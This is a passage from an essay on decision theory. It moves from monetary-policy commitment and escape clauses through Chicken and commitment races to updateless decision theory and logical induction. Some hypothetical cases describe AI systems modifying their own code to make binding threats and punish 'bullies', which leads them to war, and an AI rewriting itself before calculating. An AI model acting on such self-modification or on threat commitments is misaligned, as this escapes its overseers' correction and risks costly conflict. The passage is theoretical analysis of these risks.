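The committed policy works only if the public can tell whether the bank is following it. If nobody else ever observes ε, the bank can create too much inflation and blame it on a bad shock. It may then have to choose between the fixed rule and discretion. The fixed rule has the lower expected loss when s² is less than 2k². In the table, the bank should therefore follow the rule if the variance is 1 and use discretion if it is 4.

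A central bank that deals with the same public for years may not need a formal rule. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) found that concern for reputation can partly replace one. The outcomes in their model are weighted averages of those under discretion and those under the ideal rule, and they are closer to those under discretion when the bank cares less about the future.

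Suppose there is no shock, k is 1, and people respond to a broken promise by expecting the discretionary inflation rate for one year. If people expect zero inflation, surprising them with inflation of ½ reduces the bank's loss this year from 1 to 0.5 but raises next year's from 1 to 2. The bank therefore keeps a promise of zero inflation if it cares at least half as much about next year as about this one. If it cares only a quarter as much, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is 1/3.

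Another remedy is an *escape clause*, which lets the policymaker break a rule but imposes a penalty for doing so. In Lohmann's 1992 model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and can dismiss him if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so inflation stays low. After an extreme shock the threat of dismissal is credible, so the banker sets the policy the government wants.

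A simpler clause shows what can be gained. Suppose k is 1 and the shock is zero in 90% of cases, +4 in 5% and −4 in 5%. The bank must keep inflation at zero unless it incurs a penalty of 0.6, in which case it may choose any inflation rate.

| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Discretion | 2.80 |
| Zero inflation always | 2.60 |
| Zero inflation with an escape clause | 1.91 |
| Committed policy, if the public could check the shock | 1.80 |

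In an ordinary year, using the clause would reduce the bank's loss by only about 0.55, which is less than the penalty, so the bank doesn't use it. After an extreme shock, using the clause reduces the loss by at least 4.3. The public doesn't have to observe the shock, because the penalty makes the clause worth using only when the shock is large. If the penalty were below 0.55, the bank would also use the clause in ordinary years.

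*How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) similarly treats the strength of a commitment as the penalty for breaking it. A commitment can then be strong enough to withstand ordinary temptations but not an emergency. Updateless decision theory has no such penalty, because it assumes an agent can simply do what its policy prescribes.

Haubrich and Ritter point out that a government that hasn't committed to a rule can still do so later, but may be unable to go back once it has, so it has a reason to wait. In their numerical example, a fixed rule is better than permanent discretion whatever the current shock. But a government that sees the shock and can put off committing until next year keeps its discretion for now in about 30% of cases. More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. For the same reason, a government that already has a rule it can break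 only by accepting some loss will be slow to give it up. Two governments in the same situation may have different policies because of their histories.

### Limits on later choices

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies which options a person should rule out in advance if she expects to learn more about her needs before she decides how much to save, but also expects to be tempted to spend too much. It finds that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings.

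Suppose you ought to save $10, $20, $30 or $40 in a given month, with equal probability. You will find out which, but temptation will make you save $10 too little. If the harm is the square of the error, the average harm is 100 with no restriction and 125 if you fix your savings at $25 every month. If you set a minimum of $15 and choose freely above it, you save $15, $15, $20 and $30 in the four cases, and the average harm falls to 62.5. The minimum keeps temptation from taking your savings below $15, but still lets you use what you learn when you ought to save $30 or $40.

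The best arrangement may also include penalties that benefit nobody. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the 2006 results and showed that "burning" money can be worthwhile, even when the person's need for cash is greatest. A penalty on large withdrawals discourages her from claiming a great need when she has only a small one. Halac and Yared applied the approach to governments that are tempted to overspend and privately observe shocks lasting more than one period.

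The saver limits her later choices because she expects to want the wrong things later. The counterfactual mugging involves no temptation, but you still have to decide in advance which things you might learn should change what you do.

### Being known to respond

A central bank's public only forecasts what the bank will do. In bargaining, each party would like the other to do the adjusting. The game of Chicken shows this if both drivers can win something:

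| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Alice dares | Both lose 10 | Alice gains 1, Bob loses 1 |
| Alice swerves | Alice loses 1, Bob gains 1 | Nobody gains or loses |

Suppose Alice sees Bob's move before she makes hers. Bob dares if he knows that she will choose her best response to his move, and swerves if he knows that she will dare whatever he does. The predictor in the earlier version of the game does the same.

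Seeing Bob's move can therefore leave Alice worse off. If the drivers choose at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which each dares 10% of the time. Seeing Bob's move would help Alice if he didn't expect her to see it, but it hurts her if he does.

| Does Alice see Bob's move first? | Does Bob know? | Alice's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | −0.1 |
| Yes | No | +0.8 |
| Yes | Yes | −1 |

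Good's theorem doesn't apply to the last row, because Alice's access to the information changes what Bob does. She would give up as much as 0.9 for a blindfold that Bob could see. If Bob knew that she would dare no matter what she saw, she wouldn't need the blindfold.

Bob needs to be fairly confident about Alice's method before he takes advantage of it. Let r be the probability he assigns to her responding to his move rather than daring regardless. Daring is then worth 11r − 10 to him and swerving is worth −1, so he dares only if r is above 9/11, or about 82%. Alice could try to stay hard to predict instead of committing herself. One commenter on Soto's argument suggests that an agent could base its decision on details of its past that an opponent would find hard to simulate.

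### Commitment races

If each driver gains by committing first, both have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, attributes this hurry to agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their acts, regardless of how their present options came about. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

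Which party is "first" here depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits. An agent can commit years after its opponent and still be first if it decided without finding out what the opponent had done and the opponent took its decision into account.

Suppose each driver can either wait or commit to daring before learning anything about the other. If only one commits, the other finds out and swerves. If neither commits, they play the ordinary game and each expects to lose 0.1. Let q be Alice's probability that Bob has already committed. Committing is worth (1 − q) − 10q to her, and waiting is worth −q − 0.1(1 − q). Committing is better if q is below about 11%.

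At q = 5%, for example, committing is worth 0.45 and waiting is worth about −0.15. But if Bob reasons the same way, he also commits, and they crash, which is the worst outcome in the game. Each made a good bet by their own prior, but their priors were wrong about each other, and neither could correct this by learning more without risking the loss of the first move.

Agents with good intentions can have the same problem. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about commitment races, then modify themselves to resist and severely punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard, which gives the parties gains in proportion to the most each could have received. When they meet years later, they go to war.

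The two solutions can differ substantially. Suppose the systems have 100 units to divide, and the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, in proportion to the most each could receive, which is 100 and 50. If each system insists on the solution that favors it, their demands add up to about 117 units.

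A natural objection is that no intelligent agent would be so foolish. Kokotajlo replies that agents have a reason to learn more before they commit, but that wanting to be first pushes them to act sooner than would otherwise be best, so they may commit before they are wise enough to avoid such mistakes. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people can't easily bind themselves, whereas an artificial agent could change its own code and might have less reason to worry about its reputation.

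Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't make a binding commitment. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad he couldn't commit himself. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify more work on them.

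### Learning and strategic strength

In 2024, Martín Soto argued that this dilemma has no general solution. If your act depends on what you learn about other agents, you can respond well to them, but they can also use that dependence to control you. Ignoring what you learn stops them from controlling you this way, but in a game of Chicken you may crash into someone who was never going to swerve. Soto thinks an agent faces this trade-off for every fact it might learn.

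In the monetary model, the trade-off is more serious for some facts than for others. When the public can check the shock, the committed bank makes full use of that information without losing credibility, and its policy is better than both the fixed rule and discretion. The trade-off becomes serious when the public can't check the shock, because the bank can then claim there was a bad shock to justify either a necessary response or a broken promise.

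Soto considers the suggestion that an agent could learn everything first and then decide which information to use. He replies that if this decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit that dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is updateless about the information.

In Chicken, he is right that Alice gains nothing just by adding a step in which she looks at Bob's move and then decides whether to take it into account. If Bob dares, she will want to use the information, since swerving leaves her 9 units better off, and Bob can predict this as easily as he could predict an immediate response. This procedure still assigns an act to everything Alice might observe, so it amounts to a policy she could have chosen anyway.

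But this doesn't show that every policy involves a serious loss. Suppose 5% of the drivers Alice meets are asleep and will drive straight on, while the rest know her policy and respond to it. She can see whether a driver is asleep.

| Alice's policy | Awake driver | Sleeping driver | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | +1 | −10 | +0.45 |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 | −1.00 |
| Swerve only if he is asleep | +1 | −1 | +0.90 |

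The last policy uses what Alice learns without rewarding aggression. It works because an awake driver can't take advantage of her concern for sleeping ones. If some awake drivers can convincingly pretend to be asleep, they will, and she will swerve for them. With a fraction f of such drivers, the policy is worth 0.90 − 1.9f, which is better than always daring if f is below about 24%. So how much Alice has to give up depends on how easily others can imitate the facts she responds to.

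Soto can accept this example, because he grants that an agent who knew in advance when a fact would be useful and when responding to it would be harmful could simply commit to using it only on the right occasions. But he argues that agents usually don't know this. Alice needs to know how many drivers are asleep and how many can pretend, and she has to settle on a policy before she learns much about the driver she will meet. As with the crazy predictor she had never thought of, a policy that is best by her prior can be disastrous if the prior is wrong.

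A commenter suggested that the real obstacle is game theory, not updatelessness, and Soto agreed. A single agent in a fixed environment can find the best policy under a prior. But if Alice and Bob are both choosing policies, the best policy for each depends on the other's. Each therefore needs beliefs about how the other will choose, and updatelessness doesn't supply them.

### Yudkowsky's reply

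Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early developer of these theories, objected to the idea that updateless agents are afraid of information. He says that such an agent needs to remain ignorant only if somebody specifically punishes it for knowing something, and he expects anyone who does that to end up worse off for it. On this view, the updateful Alice is the one who needs to avoid information.

Soto accepts this account of updatelessness and says he exaggerated in describing updateless agents as scared to learn. He is concerned with whether an agent lets its action depend on a piece of information. Two updateless agents can look at everything and still crash if each has a policy of daring whatever it sees. Yudkowsky's point shows that Alice has no reason to avoid looking at Bob, but it doesn't show which policy she should have when she looks.

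Yudkowsky has also suggested such a policy. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on a division, and get nothing otherwise. You think $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6 and says he has committed himself to accepting no less. An updateful agent agrees, since $4 is better than nothing. Under Yudkowsky's policy, you would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then expects slightly less than $5, so he would have done better to ask for a fair share. The same method works for larger demands, so you would accept a demand for $9 with a probability just below 5/9.

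Another of Soto's readers proposed the equivalent for Chicken. Alice would first try to coordinate with Bob, for example by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If she finds that he has committed to daring without trying to coordinate, she dares too with some probability x. Coordinating is worth zero to Bob and committing is worth 1 − 11x, so committing leaves him worse off when x is above 1/11, or about 9%.

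With this punishment, Alice expects to lose about 1.82 against a driver who has already committed, compared with 1 if she always swerved. She accepts the extra loss because punishing discourages other drivers from committing. Suppose a share c of drivers have committed regardless of her policy, and the rest will coordinate with her if she punishes and dare if she always swerves. The expected value is then −1.82c for punishing and −1 for always swerving, so punishing is better if c is below 55%.

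Soto shares the intuition that giving the best response every time is unwise, but he doubts that punishment settles the matter. Once Alice knows that Bob will dare, she needs a reason to risk a crash. Soto suspects she would have to care about fairness for its own sake, or about what happens in other branches. Bob may also not respond to the incentive, since he could have his own policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from his. Here too, whether to expect such people depends on one's prior.

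Suppose the two AI systems with 100 units to divide both adopt Yudkowsky's method but keep their different standards of fairness. If the second system demands 50 units, the first, which considers 33 fair, agrees with probability about 2/3. If the first demands 67, the second, which considers 50 fair, agrees with probability about 3/4. They fail to agree in a quarter to a third of cases, although neither is trying to exploit the other. This is much better than certain war, but they still lose a large part of what they had to share.

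Wei Dai says he has thought about commitment races on and off since 2009 without making much progress. He is less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists, even in theory, and doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either, and that he had meant to describe properties a solution would need.

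Some proposals aim to make early commitments less dangerous instead of preventing them. One would delay when a commitment becomes binding, so that each party can withdraw after seeing what the others have done. This could keep two drivers from crashing if each committed without knowing what the other had done, though they might then compete to be the one who doesn't withdraw.

Another proposal is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the game that leaves everyone at least as well off no matter how they would have bargained. For example, Alice and Bob could agree that whenever their policies would lead to a crash, they will both stop and pay a fine of 5 units instead. If the agreement doesn't change their policies, neither is worse off. But if the smaller penalty makes them more willing to dare, the agreement may not be an improvement.

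### Choosing which facts to respond to

An agent can be updateful about some facts and updateless about others. Such a *partially updateless* agent uses the first kind of fact to revise the probabilities by which it judges its policies, and the second kind only to look up what its policy prescribes. For example, an agent that is updateless about Bob's move but updateful about the weather still judges "always dare" by its prospects before Bob moved, but revises those prospects when it learns the weather.

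For Alice, the choice might look like this:

| What Alice learns | Who could exploit her response? | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| There is ice on the road | Nobody | Respond |
| Bob dares | Bob | Keep to the policy, unless too many drivers would dare regardless |
| Bob is asleep, and nobody can fake it | Nobody | Respond |
| Bob looks asleep, but could be pretending | Bob | Respond if few drivers can pretend |

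Soto notes that these theories don't all fall on a single scale from updateful to updateless. An agent that responds only to ice and one that responds only to Bob's move are both partly updateless, but neither is more updateless than the other.

The agent has to make this choice using the beliefs it has before it learns the facts. Soto thinks the agent may find useful patterns, such as whole subjects that are usually safe to learn about. He thinks these patterns might even work so well that advanced agents would have little trouble cooperating. But he gives less than even odds that most advanced agents will reliably avoid commitment races.

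Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. As a Go player improves, it becomes easier for her to beat any particular human, but no easier to beat a copy of herself. Agents that understand bargaining better can find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take advantage of each other.

Soto also compares committing early to staking everything on a favorable bet. At q = 5%, committing to dare has a positive expected value, but if a crash permanently eliminates a driver, only about 36% of those who commit will survive 20 encounters. More cautious agents may last longer, but they may also lose most of their resources to bullies. Soto doesn't know which effect would be stronger.

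Alice can face the same difficulty without seeing what Bob does on the road. She might work out what he will do by thinking about his incentives, and if he can tell that she will do this and act on her prediction, he can take advantage of it just as if she had watched him move.

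## Facts learnt by thinking

If Alice works out Bob's move by thinking about his incentives, she learns something without observing anything new. You can also learn by thinking what a program will output or whether a large number is prime. *Computational uncertainty*, which many writers call logical uncertainty, is uncertainty about facts that follow from what you already know but haven't yet been worked out by you. An updateless agent could treat the result of a calculation like any other observation and use it only to look up an action in its policy. Or it could let the result change the probabilities it uses to judge policies.

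### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Nesov followed his original post with a version without a coin. Omega tells you that it has just worked out the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid in the even case.

Before you do any calculation, you might give "odd" and "even" a probability of one half each. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 on average, as it was with the coin. But the 10,000th digit of pi could never have been odd, whereas a coin can land either way and you can't work out the result by thinking. The world in which you collect the $10,000 therefore contains a contradiction, and with enough computing power you would have known this before Omega arrived. The probabilities of one half also assume that Omega didn't choose the digit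 because it was even. If it had, people who pay would lose $100 every time.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will face Omega in its place, and the AI will receive the program's winnings. The AI can't calculate the digit in time, but the program can. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if the digit is even. This is a choice about whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so an AI that considers both equally likely takes it. If the AI would not itself pay after doing the calculation, it has a motive to rewrite itself beforehand. To avoid having that motive, it must keep giving weight to the possibility that the digit is odd after proving otherwise, even when the proof looks as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

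Like other arguments from self-modification, this one has no force for an AI that already knows the answer.

### What Omega has to work out

When the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what you would have done if it had been even. This is hard to define if you always check the digit yourself, because a correct calculation can't give the wrong answer. Nesov suggests that Omega could alter your program. For the 10,001st digit, which is 5, Omega would find the step that calculates whether the digit is even, replace the result with "even", and run the rest.

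One reader asked what Omega would do if it used the fact that zero is even instead of a digit of pi. Your reasoning depends on that fact in so many places that Omega would have no single step to replace, and its answer would depend on how it chose to alter you. The answer is definite if Omega considers only what you would do if *told* that the digit is even, since it can then run your program unaltered on that message. Wei Dai noticed that Nesov's method could also give you another reason to pay. If your calculation comes out even, you may be the altered copy, so you can't be sure that the digit really is even.

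A *counterpossible* is a claim about what would follow from something impossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents embedded in their environments need a way to reason about such claims, and they examine one approach based on graphs and another based on searching for proofs. A false statement implies everything, so "the digit is even" implies both that you pay and that you refuse. In the discussion of the successor program, a commenter also turned to proofs, proposing that Omega could go by whichever implication has the shorter one. But if the digit is easy to calculate, both proofs may be short for reasons that have nothing to do with you.

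Nesov also describes a version of the problem without impossible worlds, in which Omega picks at random which digit of pi to use. In the branch where you win, Omega picks an odd digit, such as the 10,001st, and considers what you would do if it had picked an even one, such as the 10,000th. You are uncertain about Omega's choice, which is an ordinary fact, so knowing every digit of pi doesn't affect the value of the policy. The problem involves a counterpossible only if Omega was always going to use the 10,000th digit.

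### A prior over mathematics

Standard probability theory requires an agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them, including every digit of pi. An agent whose prior met this requirement would give "odd" a probability of zero and refuse to pay. To be uncertain about the digit, the agent needs probabilities that break some of the usual rules, and it isn't obvious what those probabilities should be.

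Much of this work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers tried several constructions. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes one that scores a complete mathematical theory by its chance of satisfying a randomly chosen consistency requirement. A theory with one wrong digit of pi could still score well, but the construction had problems when Omega had to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit were different.

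A reasoner's earliest mathematical beliefs may also be close to arbitrary. At Nesov's stakes, paying is the better policy if the probability of "odd" is above 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose a new reasoner starts at 0.5% for no particular reason. It expects to lose $49.50 by paying, so its best policy is to refuse. Later it discovers that about half the known digits of pi are odd, and sees that 50% would have been a more sensible starting point. If it is updateless about everything it works out, this discovery can't change the 0.5%. It might even start with high probabilities for both a statement and its negation.

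Demski and colleagues call such a prior "terrible" and doubt that an agent should keep to commitments it would have made under that prior. A broad prior over possible worlds can be a reasonable summary of ignorance, but an agent that has barely begun to think can't defend its opinions about arithmetic in that way. Letting the agent think for longer would improve the prior, but the agent may then calculate the digit that Omega will ask about. *Coherent Care* calls the question of which mathematical truths the prior should include one of the main philosophical problems for supporters of UDT.

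### Logical induction

A traditional argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The argument assumes that the bookie knows no more than you do. A bookie who has calculated the 10,000th digit can win money from you, but that doesn't make your even odds irrational. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the old test with a weaker one. Its algorithm gives every statement in a formal language a probability and revises these probabilities as it runs. The probabilities are treated as market prices, and the algorithm passes the test if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

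An algorithm that passes this test is a *logical inductor*. In the long run, its probabilities converge, and its probability for any provable statement approaches 1. It also learns patterns among mathematical facts, often long before it could check the individual cases. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, which is far beyond the reach of any computer. If such digits have no pattern that an efficient calculation can detect, a logical inductor learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10%. But the test permits any finite number of mistakes. An inductor could be certain that 2 + 2 = 5 for its first million steps and still satisfy every long-run guarantee, so the theory does not improve the beliefs that an updateless agent would start from.

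### What a thinking agent observes

Demski and colleagues instead hope to limit the damage by having an agent act as if it had updated on a calculation whenever that is advantageous. Similarly, the agent should update on Omega's demonstration flips if Omega also updates on them. The agent's later beliefs about mathematics would then guide most of its decisions, however bad its earliest ones were. Showing that an agent does this would require splitting the value of its policy into a sum over observations, which needs a list of observations and a probability for each.

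A thinking agent has no obvious list of possible observations, because its beliefs can change while nothing reaches its senses. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire belief state, meaning all the probabilities it currently holds, as the observation. A policy then assigns an act to every belief state the agent might reach. Using only the statements the agent knows would leave out the details of the limited inferences it has drawn from them, which are also part of what it knows.

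These belief states are too large for the agent to reason about, as Bob's possible beliefs were for Alice when she wanted to trust his opinion. A logical inductor gives actual prices to only finitely many statements at a time. A sentence describing its whole belief state has to list all those statements and their prices, so it is far longer than any of them. The inductor will eventually price that sentence, but by then its belief state will have grown.

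Sam Eisenstat has proposed a repair called *Bayesian Logical Induction*, which Demski and colleagues describe from his unpublished work. It keeps the inductor's prices for "small" statements, apart from some rounding, and adds probabilities for "large" ones, including descriptions of future belief states. The inductor's long-run guarantees don't depend on the large statements, so Eisenstat is free to impose extra rules on them. One is the reflection principle, applied to the agent's own beliefs tomorrow. The other is that today's probability for a statement φ must be the average, over the belief states Q that the agent might reach tomorrow, of the probability that Q gives φ:

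P today(φ) = Σ P today(tomorrow's state is Q) × Q(φ)

Suppose the agent assigns 50% to "odd" today and thinks that more calculation will change this to either 90% or 40%. It must then expect to reach 90% with probability 20% and 40% with probability 80%, since 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. When it reaches one of these states, it can treat the change as an ordinary update on the observation "my belief state is now Q", so UDT has the observations it needs.

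An agent can also satisfy these rules by being certain that its beliefs will never change. It would then have assigned zero prior probability to any change that did occur. Observing such a change adds nothing to the value of any policy, so UDT would give the agent no guidance about what to do afterward. The agent's small beliefs would probably not support this certainty. Demski and colleagues take the conflict as a sign that Eisenstat's rules are incomplete.

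UDT also has to estimate what would happen if the agent responded to belief state Q with act a, and a sentence about Q is very long. Demski and colleagues suggest two more requirements. The first is that the expected value of A + B should equal the expected value of A plus the expected value of B. The second, which Martín Soto proposed, is that an agent that believes something about every case should believe it about each particular case, however long the description. For example, if it believes that Omega rewards every policy of paying, it should believe this about a policy of paying that would take a million pages to write out. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 work under computational uncertainty and lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, but they call the ideas preliminary.

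### Earlier attempts

Garrabrant has explained that the mathematical case is much harder because an agent that is updateless about calculations has to leave its later decisions to a later self that knows more mathematics than it does. It therefore has the same problem of trust as an agent that builds a more intelligent successor. An agent that is updateless about observations leaves its later decisions to a simple policy that it understands.

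He had hoped to make progress with a kind of logical inductor that starts without any theorems and learns them only by conditioning. *Universal Inductors* presents this as a better framework for thinking about updatelessness in mathematics. In the agent he designed, one part would prove facts, and another would choose a policy for responding to whatever the first part proved. He later explained why this fails on the digit of pi. A short program generates pi, so a sequence that follows pi is simple. A sequence that matches pi for 9,999 digits and then differs takes much longer to describe. A powerful universal inductor therefore gives almost no weight to a wrong 10,000th digit, even if it has never been given the rules of arithmetic. It can be uncertain which theory describes its world, but the mugging requires uncertainty about the result of a calculation.

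*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes a more modest method. The agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses its beliefs to choose a policy for acting on what a much longer run will reveal. If the short run finds the digit equally likely to be odd or even, the agent chooses to pay, and still pays after the long run finds that the digit is even. The result depends on the length of the short run. A modern computer can calculate 10,000 digits of pi in well under a second, so an agent that thinks for a minute before choosing its policy may already know the answer and refuse to pay. If it thinks too briefly, its policy rests on nearly arbitrary beliefs. According to the post, the method should handle several standard problems but offer little of the insight that a real solution would bring.

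In 2023, Soto and Demski set out extra conditions on logical inductors that were enough to define a version of UDT for agents with computational uncertainty. Demski and colleagues later judged that this version was not very good, and the work produced no tiling theorem. Soto has said that he and Demski first hoped to get all the benefits of using information and all the strategic benefits of not responding to it. He now thinks this is impossible by definition.

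### Updating on calculations only

One of Soto's readers proposed the simpler rule of updating on everything you calculate but staying updateless about what you observe. An agent that follows this rule pays the hitchhiker's driver and pays Omega after a coin toss, but doesn't make sacrifices for worlds in which arithmetic is different. It also doesn't need a prior from before it knew any mathematics, because it judges its policies by the best mathematics it has worked out so far.

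| The agent updates on | Coin toss | Digit picked at random | Digit fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations and calculations | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Calculations only | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Neither | Pays | Pays | Pays if it first gave "odd" more than about 1% |

In the table, the agent checks the digit before it decides. The compromise gives up the expected $4,950 only in the last column, where Omega was always going to use that digit. The reader accepts this loss because he doesn't expect such cases to be common.

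His main reason for the rule is that it never discourages clear thinking. An agent that is updateless about calculations may be stuck with a policy it chose when it had barely thought about the problem, whereas an agent following the rule always takes new reasoning into account. This would also remove one cause of commitment races, since an agent that is going to revise its policy after further reasoning would gain nothing by settling on one before thinking about what its rival would do.

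The claim about clear thinking is too strong. Suppose Omega has told the agent that a fixed digit is even, but the agent hasn't calculated the digit itself. Omega's message is an observation, so the agent still treats odd and even as equally likely when it evaluates its policy, and it pays. If it calculates the digit, it refuses. Before Omega's visit, it would therefore give up as much as $4,950 to ensure it never calculated the digit. An agent that is updateless about both kinds of fact can calculate the digit and still pay.

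Soto objects that no sharp line separates facts we calculate from facts we observe. He cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that we test our beliefs against experience as a whole, and that they don't divide neatly into truths of logic and truths about the world. Soto isn't sure that this matters in practice, and the reader replies that the line is easy to draw for a given agent, which observes whatever arrives through its senses and calculates whatever it works out internally. This rule is clear enough to program, but it can make the agent's choice depend on something that seems irrelevant. For example, the agent pays Omega if it reads "8" on a pocket calculator, which counts as an observation, but refuses if it works out the same digit in its head.

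Another commenter suggests a different test, which counts a fact as mathematical if unlimited computing power would settle it. Even with that power, an agent would still need observation to tell which of several possible worlds it is in. By this test, the number on the calculator's display is a mathematical fact, however the agent learned it. But the display also carries ordinary information, such as whether the calculator works, so the agent would have to separate the two kinds of information before it could update.

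Soto is more worried that other agents will exploit anyone who follows the rule, as Bob can in Chicken if he knows that Alice will work out his move and respond to it. Soto would be willing to update on calculations if he were confident that others would not exploit this. He thinks such restraint is unlikely, partly because agents may start from different priors and make commitments before they have thought long enough to agree. But he expects most reasoning to be safe in practice.

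The reader answers that an agent can make up for some of these losses by binding itself, for example by building another agent that will pay. It has to do this before it calculates the digit or works out what Bob will do. Soto points out that the agent would then be choosing its commitment before it had thought much about anything, so it might choose a bad one.
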